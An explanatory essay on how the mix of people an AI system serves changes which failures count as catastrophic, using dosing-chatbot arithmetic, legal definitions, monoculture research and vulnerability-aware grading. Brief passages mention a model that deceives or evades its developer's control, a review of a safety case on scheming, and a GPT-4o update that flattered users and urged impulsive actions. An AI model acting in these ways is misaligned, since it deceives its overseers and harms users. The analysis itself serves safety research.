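# How the makeup of the population served changes which AI failures count as catastrophic

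## What is meant by a population, a base rate and a catastrophic failure

AI systems now answer medical questions, read scans, screen job applicants and talk with people in distress, and all of them make errors. The harm an error does depends partly on the system and partly on the people it reaches, including their age, their illnesses, the language they speak, and how common the condition the system tries to detect is among them. A system can therefore become far more dangerous when its operator offers it to a different group of people, even if its failure rate stays the same. Researchers in machine learning, medicine and safety engineering have each worked on part of this problem, and they use some of the same words, especially "catastrophic", in different senses.

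Suppose people ask a health chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in North America) to take or give for a fever, and it replies with double the correct dose. A healthy adult who follows the answer for one evening will most likely notice nothing, because a single doubled dose is still well short of a dangerous one. A parent who gives a baby the doubled infant dose every few hours for three days may end up in hospital with a child whose liver is failing. A frail patient who weighs 45 kilograms, eats little, takes a blood thinner and already gets paracetamol from a cold remedy could suffer liver damage sooner, with a higher risk of bleeding. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) describes such harms as context-dependent, meaning that "the same advice poses different risks for different users", and contrasts them with dangers such as cyberattacks, which testers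 usually assess without asking who the user is.

### The people a system serves

The *deployment population* is everyone a system serves or affects once it is in use. For the chatbot, this includes the baby, who never types a question. Medical device makers already distinguish users from patients. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), which reproduces the international guidance ISO/TR 24971 on managing device risks, lists the make-up of both populations among the factors a manufacturer should consider when estimating the probability of harm.

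*Composition* means the share of each group within that population. For example, a general phone app that offers the chatbot might get 95% of its dosing questions from healthy adults asking for themselves, 2% from parents of infants and 3% from frail patients. If a home-care agency installs the same chatbot, 90% of the questions might come from frail patients and 10% from healthy adults.

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is how common a condition or outcome is in a population before anyone makes a prediction. In this example, the condition is that the standard adult dose would be dangerous for the person about to take it, which we assume is true of no healthy adults, every infant and a third of frail patients. The base rate in the phone app is then the 2% of users who are infants plus a third of the 3% who are frail, or 3%. At the home-care agency it is a third of the 90% who are frail, or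 30%. The chatbot is the same and no individual patient became more fragile, so the tenfold increase comes from the different mix of people.

The *failure rate* is how often the system errs for a given group and kind of case, and *severity* is how much harm a given error does to a given person. The two can vary separately. If the chatbot doubles the dose for one question in a thousand, regardless of who asks, the failure rate is equal across groups but severity is very unequal. If it also errs more often for infants, because calculating doses by body weight takes more arithmetic, both are worse for the same group.

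### The four outcomes of a yes/no prediction

Many AI systems give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a message comes from someone at risk. Suppose the chatbot's developer adds a check that scores every dosing question for danger. When the score exceeds a cut-off, called the *decision threshold*, the check raises an alarm and passes the question to a pharmacist. Each question has four possible outcomes, because the check either raises an alarm or stays silent, and the standard dose either is or is not dangerous for that person. The table gives invented counts for 10,000 questions from the phone app, where the base rate is 3%.

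| | Standard dose is dangerous (300 questions) | Standard dose is safe (9,700 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Check raises an alarm | 270 true alarms | 485 false alarms |
| Check stays silent | 30 missed cases | 9,215 correct silences |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the check flags, here 270 of 300, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag, here 9,215 of 9,700, or 95%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are true, here 270 of 755, or about 36%. Nearly two in three of the alarms a pharmacist works through are therefore unnecessary.

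The two kinds of error add up to 515 wrong results in 10,000, an overall failure rate of about 5%. This rate is a poor measure of danger, because a check that never raised an alarm would have a lower one, 3% (300 wrong results), and would miss every infant and every frail patient at risk. The *error profile* counts missed cases and false alarms separately for each group. The distinction matters in this example because a false alarm makes someone wait for the pharmacist, while a missed case can lead to a baby's death.

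That last outcome would not qualify as "catastrophic" under the laws that now govern the most advanced AI models, though the word seems natural for it. The reasons lie in how legislators, engineers and economists have defined the term.

### Counting victims and damage

California and New York use the same definition of catastrophic risk in their AI laws (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its wording of the definition dates from 3 April 2026.

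Under both statutes the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it must arise from the way a frontier developer develops, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The risk must be that the model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss. In that incident the model must be doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

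Both states also exclude risks from information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not contribute materially to that harm. Neither state counts a fall in the value of shares as property damage. New York's version of that rule is in a separate section of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 2026 amendment that replaced the original article.

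The number fifty has no scientific basis, and New York started with a higher one. The original RAISE wording, available from the New York State Senate, defined "critical harm" as one hundred or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least a billion dollars in damages. Other organizations also set higher thresholds. OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves "severe harm" for thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind gave no definition in its written argument that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers. The outside reviewers of that argument therefore made their own. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they looked at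 the RAISE Act and at a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, on which severe harm means 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds, from one incident. They settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or more than a billion in losses.

These thresholds differ by a factor of twenty or more, but each is an absolute number that does not depend on who the victims are or how many people were exposed.

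The statutes also have a second, lower trigger. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and a single death or bodily injury can be enough to qualify. But the death or injury must result from theft of or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or from loss of control over the model. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model that deceives its own developer in ways that raise such a risk. A wrong dose given in an ordinary reply to a user who asked about dosage fits none of these categories.

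### Grading the consequence for one person

Safety engineers use "catastrophic" for much smaller harms. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) sorts the possible results of a mishap into four severity categories. A hazard is catastrophic if it could lead to one death, one permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The next category down, "critical", covers permanent partial disability and injuries that might put three or more people in hospital. The financial threshold for "catastrophic" is a hundredth of the one in the AI statutes, and the casualty threshold is one person instead of fifty-one.

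ISO/TR 24971, the medical device guidance, contains a similar five-step scale whose top step, "Catastrophic / Fatal", is for harm that results in death. Permanent impairment or irreversible injury is one step lower. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition presents this scale only as an example, since manufacturers choose and justify their own levels for each device. A shorter scale in the same guidance puts both death and loss of a bodily function under "significant". A device maker could therefore call a fatal outcome something other than "catastrophic", but it would have to describe the outcome and record the level in its risk file. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, also has its own categories of severe harm for teenagers.

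With a line this low, engineers cannot use the label alone to decide whether a product may be used, so they combine it with a probability. In the Department of Defense standard, a catastrophic hazard that will probably occur carries a high risk, one that is remote carries a serious risk, and one that is improbable, generally meaning less likely than one in a million, carries a medium risk. People with the authority to do so may accept any of these risks after following the required steps. The AI statutes instead use the word to define which risks a developer's published safety framework must address. If a legislature set that line at one death, the statute would cover almost every consumer product with a large enough user base, which is a fair argument for the higher number but does not make the smaller harms minor.

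In this approach, the makeup of the population affects the probability of harm. Under the device guidance, manufacturers should keep probability out of the severity levels, so a death has the same severity whoever the patient is. The guidance also suggests splitting the probability of harm into the probability that a person is exposed to the hazard and the probability that exposure leads to harm. In the paracetamol case, the probability of exposure might be equal for everyone who asks, but the probability that exposure leads to harm is close to zero for the healthy adult and substantial for the infant. A manufacturer that estimates this second probability from healthy adults alone will therefore place the hazard in the wrong row of its risk table.

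The guidance lists software failure among the events whose probability is hard to estimate, and it advises judging risk by severity alone when a harm's probability can't be estimated. The Department of Defense standard instead replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. It requires the most analysis for software that acts by itself on dangerous equipment and less for software that informs a person's decision. Under that scheme, a program that sets an infusion pump gets closer scrutiny than a chatbot that tells a parent the dose, although both could kill the same child. The lighter scrutiny makes sense when the person deciding is a trained operator who can spot an absurd number, but less sense when that person is a tired parent at night.

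### Measuring harm against the size of the community

Economists who deal with disasters have reason to ask what share of a society was struck, because the share affects whether the society can recover. The International Monetary Fund runs a trust that pays the debt service of very poor countries after an exceptional natural disaster. Under the trust's legal instrument, *Catastrophe Containment and Relief Trust Fund*, a country qualifies when the disaster has killed, injured or displaced a large part of the population, normally at least a third, and has also either destroyed more than a quarter of the country's productive capacity or done damage worth more than its annual GDP. IBTimes UK reported that Nepal received no relief from the trust after the 2015 earthquake because it met the condition on people affected but not the economic one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also uses a share, applying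 "catastrophic" only to risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people.

A failure can kill too few people to meet a fixed threshold but still kill a large share of a group. Forty deaths fall below the statutory threshold of fifty-one victims. If all forty were among the 100 patients of one dialysis clinic, or the 110 remaining speakers of a language, most people would call the event a catastrophe for that group, and the share killed would exceed the IMF's threshold of a third.

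The same fraction is very lenient for large populations. In any community of more than 150 people, a third is more than fifty, so the IMF's population test is harder to meet than the fifty-person count. In a country of 60 million, it would take 20 million victims, and an AI developer that applied the test nationally could call a million deaths less than catastrophic. A smaller fraction would help, but somebody would still have to decide which community to divide by. The same forty deaths can be over a third of a minority-language community, a much smaller share of a city and almost none of a country's population, so an operator that wants a low figure will prefer to divide by the largest population.

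### Sixty deaths in sixty conversations

The differences matter most when people are harmed one at a time. Suppose the chatbot runs on a frontier model and answers ten million dosing questions in a year, and that sixty frail patients die that year after following its advice to take doubled doses. The sixty conversations took place in different towns and months.

The sixty deaths exceed the threshold of fifty, but the statutes require a single incident, and these look like sixty separate ones. Neither statute defines "incident" on its own, so a lawyer might treat the release of the faulty model as one event with sixty victims. Even if the deaths counted as one incident, they would fall outside the statutory definition because of what the chatbot did. It gave no help with a weapon and did not evade anyone's control. It also did nothing that would be murder or assault if a human did it, because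 those crimes involve intent or extreme recklessness, which a mistaken answer lacks. The statutes do not list careless killing.

A single death is enough for a failure to count as catastrophic on both the Department of Defense scale and the example scale in ISO/TR 24971. The other fifty-nine deaths affect the probability rating. Sixty deaths in ten million questions is six per million, which is "remote" in the device guidance's example table. But the Department of Defense standard also describes each probability level for a whole fleet, and more than one death a week across the fleet fits its phrase "will occur frequently", which makes the risk high. The probability an assessor records therefore depends on whether the unit is the question or the population.

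The share of people harmed depends on which population the patients belonged to. Spread across a country of 60 million, the 60 victims are one person in a million, but they would have been 40% of the clients of a home-care agency that served only 150 people.

A reasonable defence of the statutes is that legislators wrote them for sudden, large events that ordinary law handles badly, and that a family that loses someone to a wrong dose may be able to turn to product liability or medical device rules instead. But those remedies start from one case and one victim, and a doctor who sees one poisoned patient has little reason to suspect a chatbot, let alone to know of fifty-nine others. A definition based on total expected harm, which multiplies the size of each group by its failure rate and the severity of the error, would count all sixty deaths wherever they happened.

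### Where the question comes from

Auditing by demographic group is one of three lines of research that led to the question of which population a failure rate describes. *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018, tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender and compared their error rates by skin type and sex. Kempermann and colleagues cite it as the classic demonstration that performance varies between groups. They add that such audits tend to stop at the disparity and seldom examine how an error affects a particular person who relies on the system.

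From 1977 to 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so companies set doses from data on mostly male volunteers. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, pairs that episode with the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated the devices mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020 a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that Black patients had dangerously low oxygen that the device showed as normal nearly three times as often as white patients did. Other researchers had documented the effect fifteen years earlier, but the devices had not changed. In both episodes the tests were sound for the people in them, and the mistake was to apply the results to people they had mostly left out. Clinical researchers now guard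 against the same mistake in prediction software through external validation, which means testing a model on patients from hospitals that played no part in building it.

Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. In the simplest kind, *prevalence shift*, only the base rate changes, and the cases and non-cases each look the same as before. The chatbot's move from the phone app to the home-care agency also changes what the cases look like. Two thirds of the dangerous questions in the app concern infants, while all of those at the agency concern frail adults. A check that learned to recognise danger mainly from mentions of a baby's weight may therefore miss the agency's cases, because few like them were in the data it learned from.

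Gaikwad applies the medical lesson to *red-teaming*, the deliberate probing of an AI system for harmful behaviour. A threat model is the list of harms, attacks and settings that a safety test covers, and Gaikwad calls the difference between the population the test was written for and the population the system serves the *threat-model coverage gap*. Gaikwad argues that a more powerful search through the list will not find a harm that is missing from it, and that people who live where the harm occurs are the most likely to notice that it is missing.

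## How group size, failure rate and severity add up to total harm

Total expected harm, the measure that would count all sixty of the chatbot's victims, comes from one line of arithmetic:

Expected harm = N × the sum, over all groups, of (s × f × v)

N is the number of exposures, the occasions on which the system could make the error. For each group, s is its share of those exposures, f is the failure rate and v is the severity, for example the chance that one error kills. A system that can fail in several ways needs a set of terms for each kind of failure. The result is a long-run average, so an expected harm of 0.25 deaths a year means about one death every four years and none in most years.

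### Where the numbers come from

Researchers often use surveys to estimate a group's share of users, but the formula needs its share of exposures. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a 2026 survey that also covered young adults, found that 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice, or about 8.2 million people nationally. Only 5.8% of those, a little under half a million, did so daily or almost daily. One daily user accounts for as many exposures in a year as several hundred people who asked once.

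OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported a similar gap in ChatGPT traffic. It estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. Applying the user share to a count of messages would overstate the number of such messages sevenfold.

The share also depends on how the group is defined. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.21% qualified under a definition that required a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, compared with 4.90%, 23 times as many, when any mental health content was enough. In a sample that people checked by hand, the model wrongly flagged 5% of the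 unrelated conversations. At that rate, it would flag about 5% of a collection with no mental health content.

People who mention stress in passing are on average in less danger than people who ask for help, so average severity should fall as a broader definition enlarges the group. A broad definition therefore does not have to inflate the estimate of harm, but combining the share of people it covers with the severity from a narrow definition would.

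Testers can estimate failure rates by simulating the users they worry about. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide, so even one group needs more than one failure rate. OpenAI fills its tests with hard cases, so the error rates from those tests cannot be used directly in the formula.

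Severity is the weakest of the estimates. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, describes users who reportedly developed delusions, harmed themselves or died by suicide after intensive conversations. Such reports cannot establish how many similar conversations ended harmlessly or whether the chatbot caused the crisis. Doctors and parents may not know to investigate, because 63.3% of those in the US survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

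### A ranking that reverses

With inputs this uncertain, the formula is more useful for comparing failures than for predicting a death toll. The numbers in this example are invented. Failure A is a wrong dose for an infant, which happens once in every 1,000 times a parent asks. Failure B is a missed interaction between two drugs in an elderly patient, which happens once in 2,000. Either error kills one time in 100. A million people each use the system once, and it serves two different populations.

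| | 30% parents of infants, 5% at-risk elderly | 5% parents of infants, 35% at-risk elderly |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of type A | 300 | 50 |
| Deaths from A | 3 | 0.5 |
| Errors of type B | 25 | 175 |
| Deaths from B | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| All deaths | 3.25 | 2.25 |

In the first population, failure A kills twelve times as many people as failure B. In the second, B kills three and a half times as many as A, even though the system is the same. Because A happens twice as often per question, it kills more people whenever there is more than one parent of an infant for every two at-risk elderly users. Both failures are equally severe, so the ranking would hold even if an error killed only one time in 10,000.

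The reversal changes which failure a developer should spend money on reducing. Suppose it can afford to halve only one of the two failure rates. In the first population, halving A saves 1.5 lives and halving B saves 0.125. In the second, halving A saves 0.25 lives and halving B saves about 0.9. A developer that moved from the first population to the second and tracked only total deaths would see them fall by almost a third, and could easily miss a sevenfold rise in deaths from drug interactions.

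The ranking also depends on the unit of severity. If the developer counted years of life lost, at 80 years for an infant and 10 for an elderly patient, the second population would lose 40 years to failure A and 17.5 to failure B, so A would rank first again. Measurement can't settle which unit is right, because the choice is a judgement about whether an early death is worse than a late one.

### Share and scale

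The number of users, N, multiplies every term in the sum, so doubling it doubles all the deaths without changing how the failures rank, which depends on the makeup of the population. The number of users does determine whether total harm passes an absolute threshold. The first population in the example suffers 3.25 deaths per million exposures, so its total passes fifty deaths at about sixteen million exposures. It would never meet the International Monetary Fund's test of a third of the population, because the fraction stays at 3.25 per million at any size.

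Even a tiny share of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. The week OpenAI published its estimates, Raicu pointed out in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania would then be about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These categories overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. A fault that affected one in a thousand of the users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent would reach 1,200 people in a week.

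The user base has since grown by half, to more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item of 3 December 2026 that cites Bloomberg. If the shares had stayed the same, the head counts would now be about 840,000 and 1.8 million. However, OpenAI does not seem to have published newer shares, and the old ones may no longer hold. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and more diverse, and the company warned from the start that small changes in method could change its estimates a lot.

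The figures also come from the company they concern. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024, as saying that AI companies tend to publish material that reflects well on them. The head counts cover people who show signs of distress, whatever its cause. They supply only the number of exposures and the group's share in the formula, and don't measure how often or how badly the chatbot fails these people.

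### The chance of at least one death

Sometimes the question is whether an event will happen at all. If each of n independent exposures has probability p of ending in the event, the chance that none does is (1−p)^n, and the chance that at least one does is 1−(1−p)^n.

For failure B in the example, p is 1 in 2,000 times 1 in 100, or 1 in 200,000. The chance of at least one death is 22% among the 50,000 at-risk elderly users in the first population and 83% among the 350,000 in the second. By the same formula, even very unlikely events become likely with enough exposures. An event with a probability of one in a million, the Department of Defense's usual threshold for "improbable", has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million exposures and is almost certain to happen in ten million.

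### How a small group can carry most of the harm

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99.5% of a system's exposures involve ordinary users, for whom it fails once in 1,000 exposures and one failure in 100,000 is fatal. The other 0.5% involve vulnerable users, for whom it fails once in 100 exposures and one failure in 100 is fatal. Per million exposures, we would expect about 0.01 deaths among ordinary users and 0.5 among vulnerable users. The vulnerable users therefore account for 0.5% of exposures and 98% of the expected deaths.

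If the failure rate for vulnerable users doubled, the average failure rate in the example would rise only from 0.105% to 0.110%, a change that most developers would attribute to noise. Expected deaths would almost double. Even if the AI failed vulnerable users no more often than everyone else, they would still suffer 83% of the harm, because failures are more severe for them.

Long sessions may concentrate exposures further. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that less than 2% of teenage users talk to the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. Each heavy user accounts for many exposures, so if the heaviest users are also the most vulnerable, their share of users will understate their share of total harm.

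### Failures that happen together

The formula for the probability of at least one event assumes that errors are independent, which can be badly wrong for a system that everyone uses. In the first population, 300,000 parents ask about an infant's dose. If the errors are independent, about 300 parents get a wrong answer and about three infants die. Suppose instead that one release of the system in 1,000 gets every infant dose wrong and the other 999 get every dose right. The failure rate averaged over releases is still 1 in 1,000, and the expected harm is still three deaths per release, but 999 releases kill nobody and one kills 3,000 infants unless someone stops it. If a catastrophe is defined by a fixed number of victims, only that release counts as one.

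Real systems fall between these extremes. OpenAI said that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that the company had not caught the problem before launch. Until OpenAI began rolling the update back on 28 April, one change in training was affecting many conversations at once.

People can protect themselves against one system's errors by asking another, provided the second system does not err on the same cases. If two chatbots each got one infant dose in 1,000 wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong one time in a million. If the second were wrong in half of the cases that the first got wrong, both would be wrong one time in 2,000, or 500 times as often.

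Researchers have studied this mostly in hiring, where they call many decision-makers' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is the more accurate choice for each decision-maker alone. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured its effect on individuals by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result above 1 means that the systems fail the same people more often than chance would explain. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the figure. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results depending on how developers adapted it.

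Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, found that commercial AI services often fail on the same inputs. On one set of spoken commands, three companies' services erred on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the recordings. They were all wrong on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. Improvements to one service rarely fixed errors that all three shared. When Amazon corrected 303 errors on one set of texts, none was on a text that both rival services had also got wrong. In dermatology, the programs were more likely to all be right or all be wrong on images of darker skin, while agreement among human doctors did not vary with skin tone. Patients with darker skin therefore have less to gain from consulting a second program.

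Language models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. The more accurate the models, the more their errors coincided. So a parent who checks a wrong dose with a second chatbot may see the mistake confirmed. Asking the same model again helps even less. In a simulated forecasting market in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

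Jo (2026) questions how much of this is a problem, pointing out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models will agree more than chance predicts whenever some questions are harder than others, even without any deeper dependence between them. Toups and colleagues had already answered this objection by arguing that difficulty depends on who is judging, and that people easily labelled the examples that every system got wrong. A patient who receives the same wrong dose three times is harmed equally under either explanation, but the explanation affects the remedy, because using a wider range of systems will not help if the cases are hard for every system.

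Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm picked a language model at random, about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with fewer than one in 300 if the firms' decisions had been independent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that some people will be shut out of every opportunity. Kim and colleagues also report an earlier argument that applicants can still gain on average, because the number of jobs stays about the same and those with offers have more choice. This argument holds only when the number of places is fixed, so that rejecting one person leaves a place for another. It doesn't apply to infant dosing, because a correct dose for one infant takes nothing from the next, and no other child benefits when two chatbots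 fail the same infant.

### Harm to people who never use the system

The formula covers people like the infant in the dosing example as long as severity includes everyone an error hurts. When the danger is a user who wants to harm others, the formula should use the share of users who are both willing and able to do so.

Suppose a system has 100 million users, of whom one in a million wants to build a weapon that could kill 1,000 people. If one in 100 of those has the skill and materials to succeed with the system's help, that leaves one person. If there is a 10% chance that the system helps that person, the expected harm is 100 deaths. Dosing and interaction errors in the first population, at 3.25 deaths per million exposures, would cause 325 deaths over 100 million exposures. On these invented numbers, ordinary errors do more total harm, but helping to build the weapon is the only failure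 that would kill more than fifty people in one incident.

The share of users willing to cause harm can fall as the share able to cause it rises, and vice versa. Very few of the pupils who use a school's homework tool could build a weapon even with help, while many of the biologists who use a laboratory assistant could, so the laboratory's risk depends far more on the share of its users who are willing to. The relevant failure rate is the rate per determined person, because someone with a harmful aim will try again after a refusal. A safeguard that fails on one attempt in 1,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

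Companies have tended to watch for this kind of harm first. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at one time looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. An estimate of total harm leaves out any harm that nobody is looking for.

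### What a total leaves out

Totals are often criticized for leaving out who is harmed. Toups and colleagues give an example in which three companies each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers. With the same error rate, everyone would get an offer if each company rejected a different pair. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports an argument by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even when overall accuracy is high.

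A change can also lower the total and still be a bad trade. Suppose an update to the medical chatbot cuts deaths from failure A in the first population from 3 to 1 but raises deaths from failure B from 0.25 to 1.25. The total falls from 3.25 to 2.25, but the at-risk elderly become five times as likely to die from B.

Each term in the sum belongs to one group and one kind of failure, so a developer can report the terms separately. Doing so would show the fivefold rise. But these figures would cover only the groups that someone thought to separate, and they would miss individuals whom every system fails for reasons unrelated to any recorded group. In the experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, shared training data generally had a stronger effect on individuals than on groups.

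A developer choosing between two versions of a system also needs a rule for weighing the harms to different groups. Bommasani and colleagues describe three: weight each group by its size, weight all groups equally, or count only the worst-off group. They warn that weighting by size can hide harm to minorities. The formula for expected harm weights by size, and the reversed ranking depends on that choice. A parent's question carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of a death in both populations, and an at-risk elderly user's carries half that. So under either of the other rules, failure A ranks first however many elderly people the system serves.

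## Why the same answer can be safe for one user and dangerous for another

The dosing and drug-interaction examples gave each group a single figure for severity. Testers rarely have that figure, because severity depends on both the answer and the person who follows it, and they usually grade an answer without knowing who that person will be.

Grading an answer without considering the user is most misleading when the answer contains no mistake. Advice to take an over-the-counter painkiller for a headache is correct for most adults, but it may seriously harm someone who takes blood thinners or has poor kidney function (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *PSG-Agent*). A tester who compared the advice with a textbook would record no failure. *PSG-Agent* therefore defines risk for an action together with a user's profile and history, so the same action can have different risk scores for different users.

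### Grading advice with and without the person

Kempermann and colleagues measured how much a grader misses when it judges an answer without considering who is asking. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money, used language models to turn the requests for advice into general questions, and kept 48 that anyone might ask. The questions covered eight themes, including debt, home buying, diet and caring for relatives, and contained nothing about the person asking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025, answered them.

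The profiles came from people with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. For each theme, they invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made each other worse, such as low income, chronic illness and nobody to turn to. The researchers kept 72 profiles, each covering 14 kinds of information, including age, income, debt, health and family situation.

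Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the answers on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It graded each answer once with only the question and answer, and again with a profile and an instruction to judge how safe the advice was for that person. Each time it rated how likely and how severe harm would be and how well the answer's warnings protected the user, then gave an overall score.

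Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", a drop of close to two points for all three models on both health and financial questions. For users of low vulnerability the scores rose slightly, to between 5.1 and 5.8. For users of medium vulnerability they fell by between half a point and a full point on health questions but by no more than 0.3 on financial ones.

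Developers who test without user profiles can also miss differences between models. On health questions, the three models scored within 0.1 of each other without profiles, but for users of medium vulnerability, GPT-5 scored 4.54 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.01.

One of the profiles describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. It is paired with a question about how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model recommended regular weighing and measuring and eating slightly less, which is sensible advice for most adults but can trigger a relapse in someone recovering from anorexia. It also advised people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only in its last line, after the instructions.

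The financial example is less convincing. A single father of two earns $18,000 a year from gig work, owes $3,500 on credit cards, has no savings and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The model suggested putting the money in a savings account while he decided. At the rates the researchers assume, over 20% on the card and about 4% on savings, waiting would cost him at least $560 a year. But the model's next step was to pay off high-interest debt, so a reader who followed the whole plan would lose little. The researchers also worry that jargon such as "CD ladders" would put him off acting at all, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

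### What people would reveal about themselves

People who ask for advice often mention their circumstances, and doing so might protect them. Kempermann and colleagues tested this in a second study. For each theme, they asked 100 regular users of language models which of the fourteen facts they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. They then added the top one, three or five facts to each question and collected new answers.

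Five facts about the user helped the highly vulnerable users most, raising their scores from about 3 to almost 4. There was still a gap between the grades with and without the full profile. With the facts the professionals had ranked highest, that gap fell from about 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9 on financial questions, and from a little over 2 points to between 1.3 and 1.4 on health questions.

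Using the users' own ranking instead made no significant difference, because the two lists largely agreed, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts on health themes and 3.75 on financial ones. So users seem to know roughly what an adviser needs to hear. Agreement among the professionals themselves varied by theme. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, it was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits, so it's unclear which facts a chatbot should ask for on those topics.

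The study probably overstates how much people reveal in real conversations, since they may type less than they tell a researcher they would. It also covered only a single question and answer, and people may reveal more when they follow up.

### The average user inside a test

Kempermann and colleagues argue that a grader without a user profile implicitly assumes an average user. Their scores for GPT-5's health advice show how the resulting error depends on the makeup of the population served. This table uses invented population shares for a general phone app and for a chatbot that a free clinic offers its patients.

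| | Score with profile | Share in the app | Share at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low vulnerability | 5.36 | 80% | 10% |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.54 | 15% | 30% |
| High vulnerability | 3.03 | 5% | 60% |
| Average score for the population | | 5.12 | 3.72 |
| Score without any profile | | 5.08 | 5.08 |

The plain test is almost exactly right for the app but overstates safety by 1.36 points for the clinic, although the model, its answers and the test are the same. In a population with only low- and high-vulnerability users, the plain score would be correct if 12% were highly vulnerable. Each additional ten percentage points of highly vulnerable users would add 0.23 to the overstatement.

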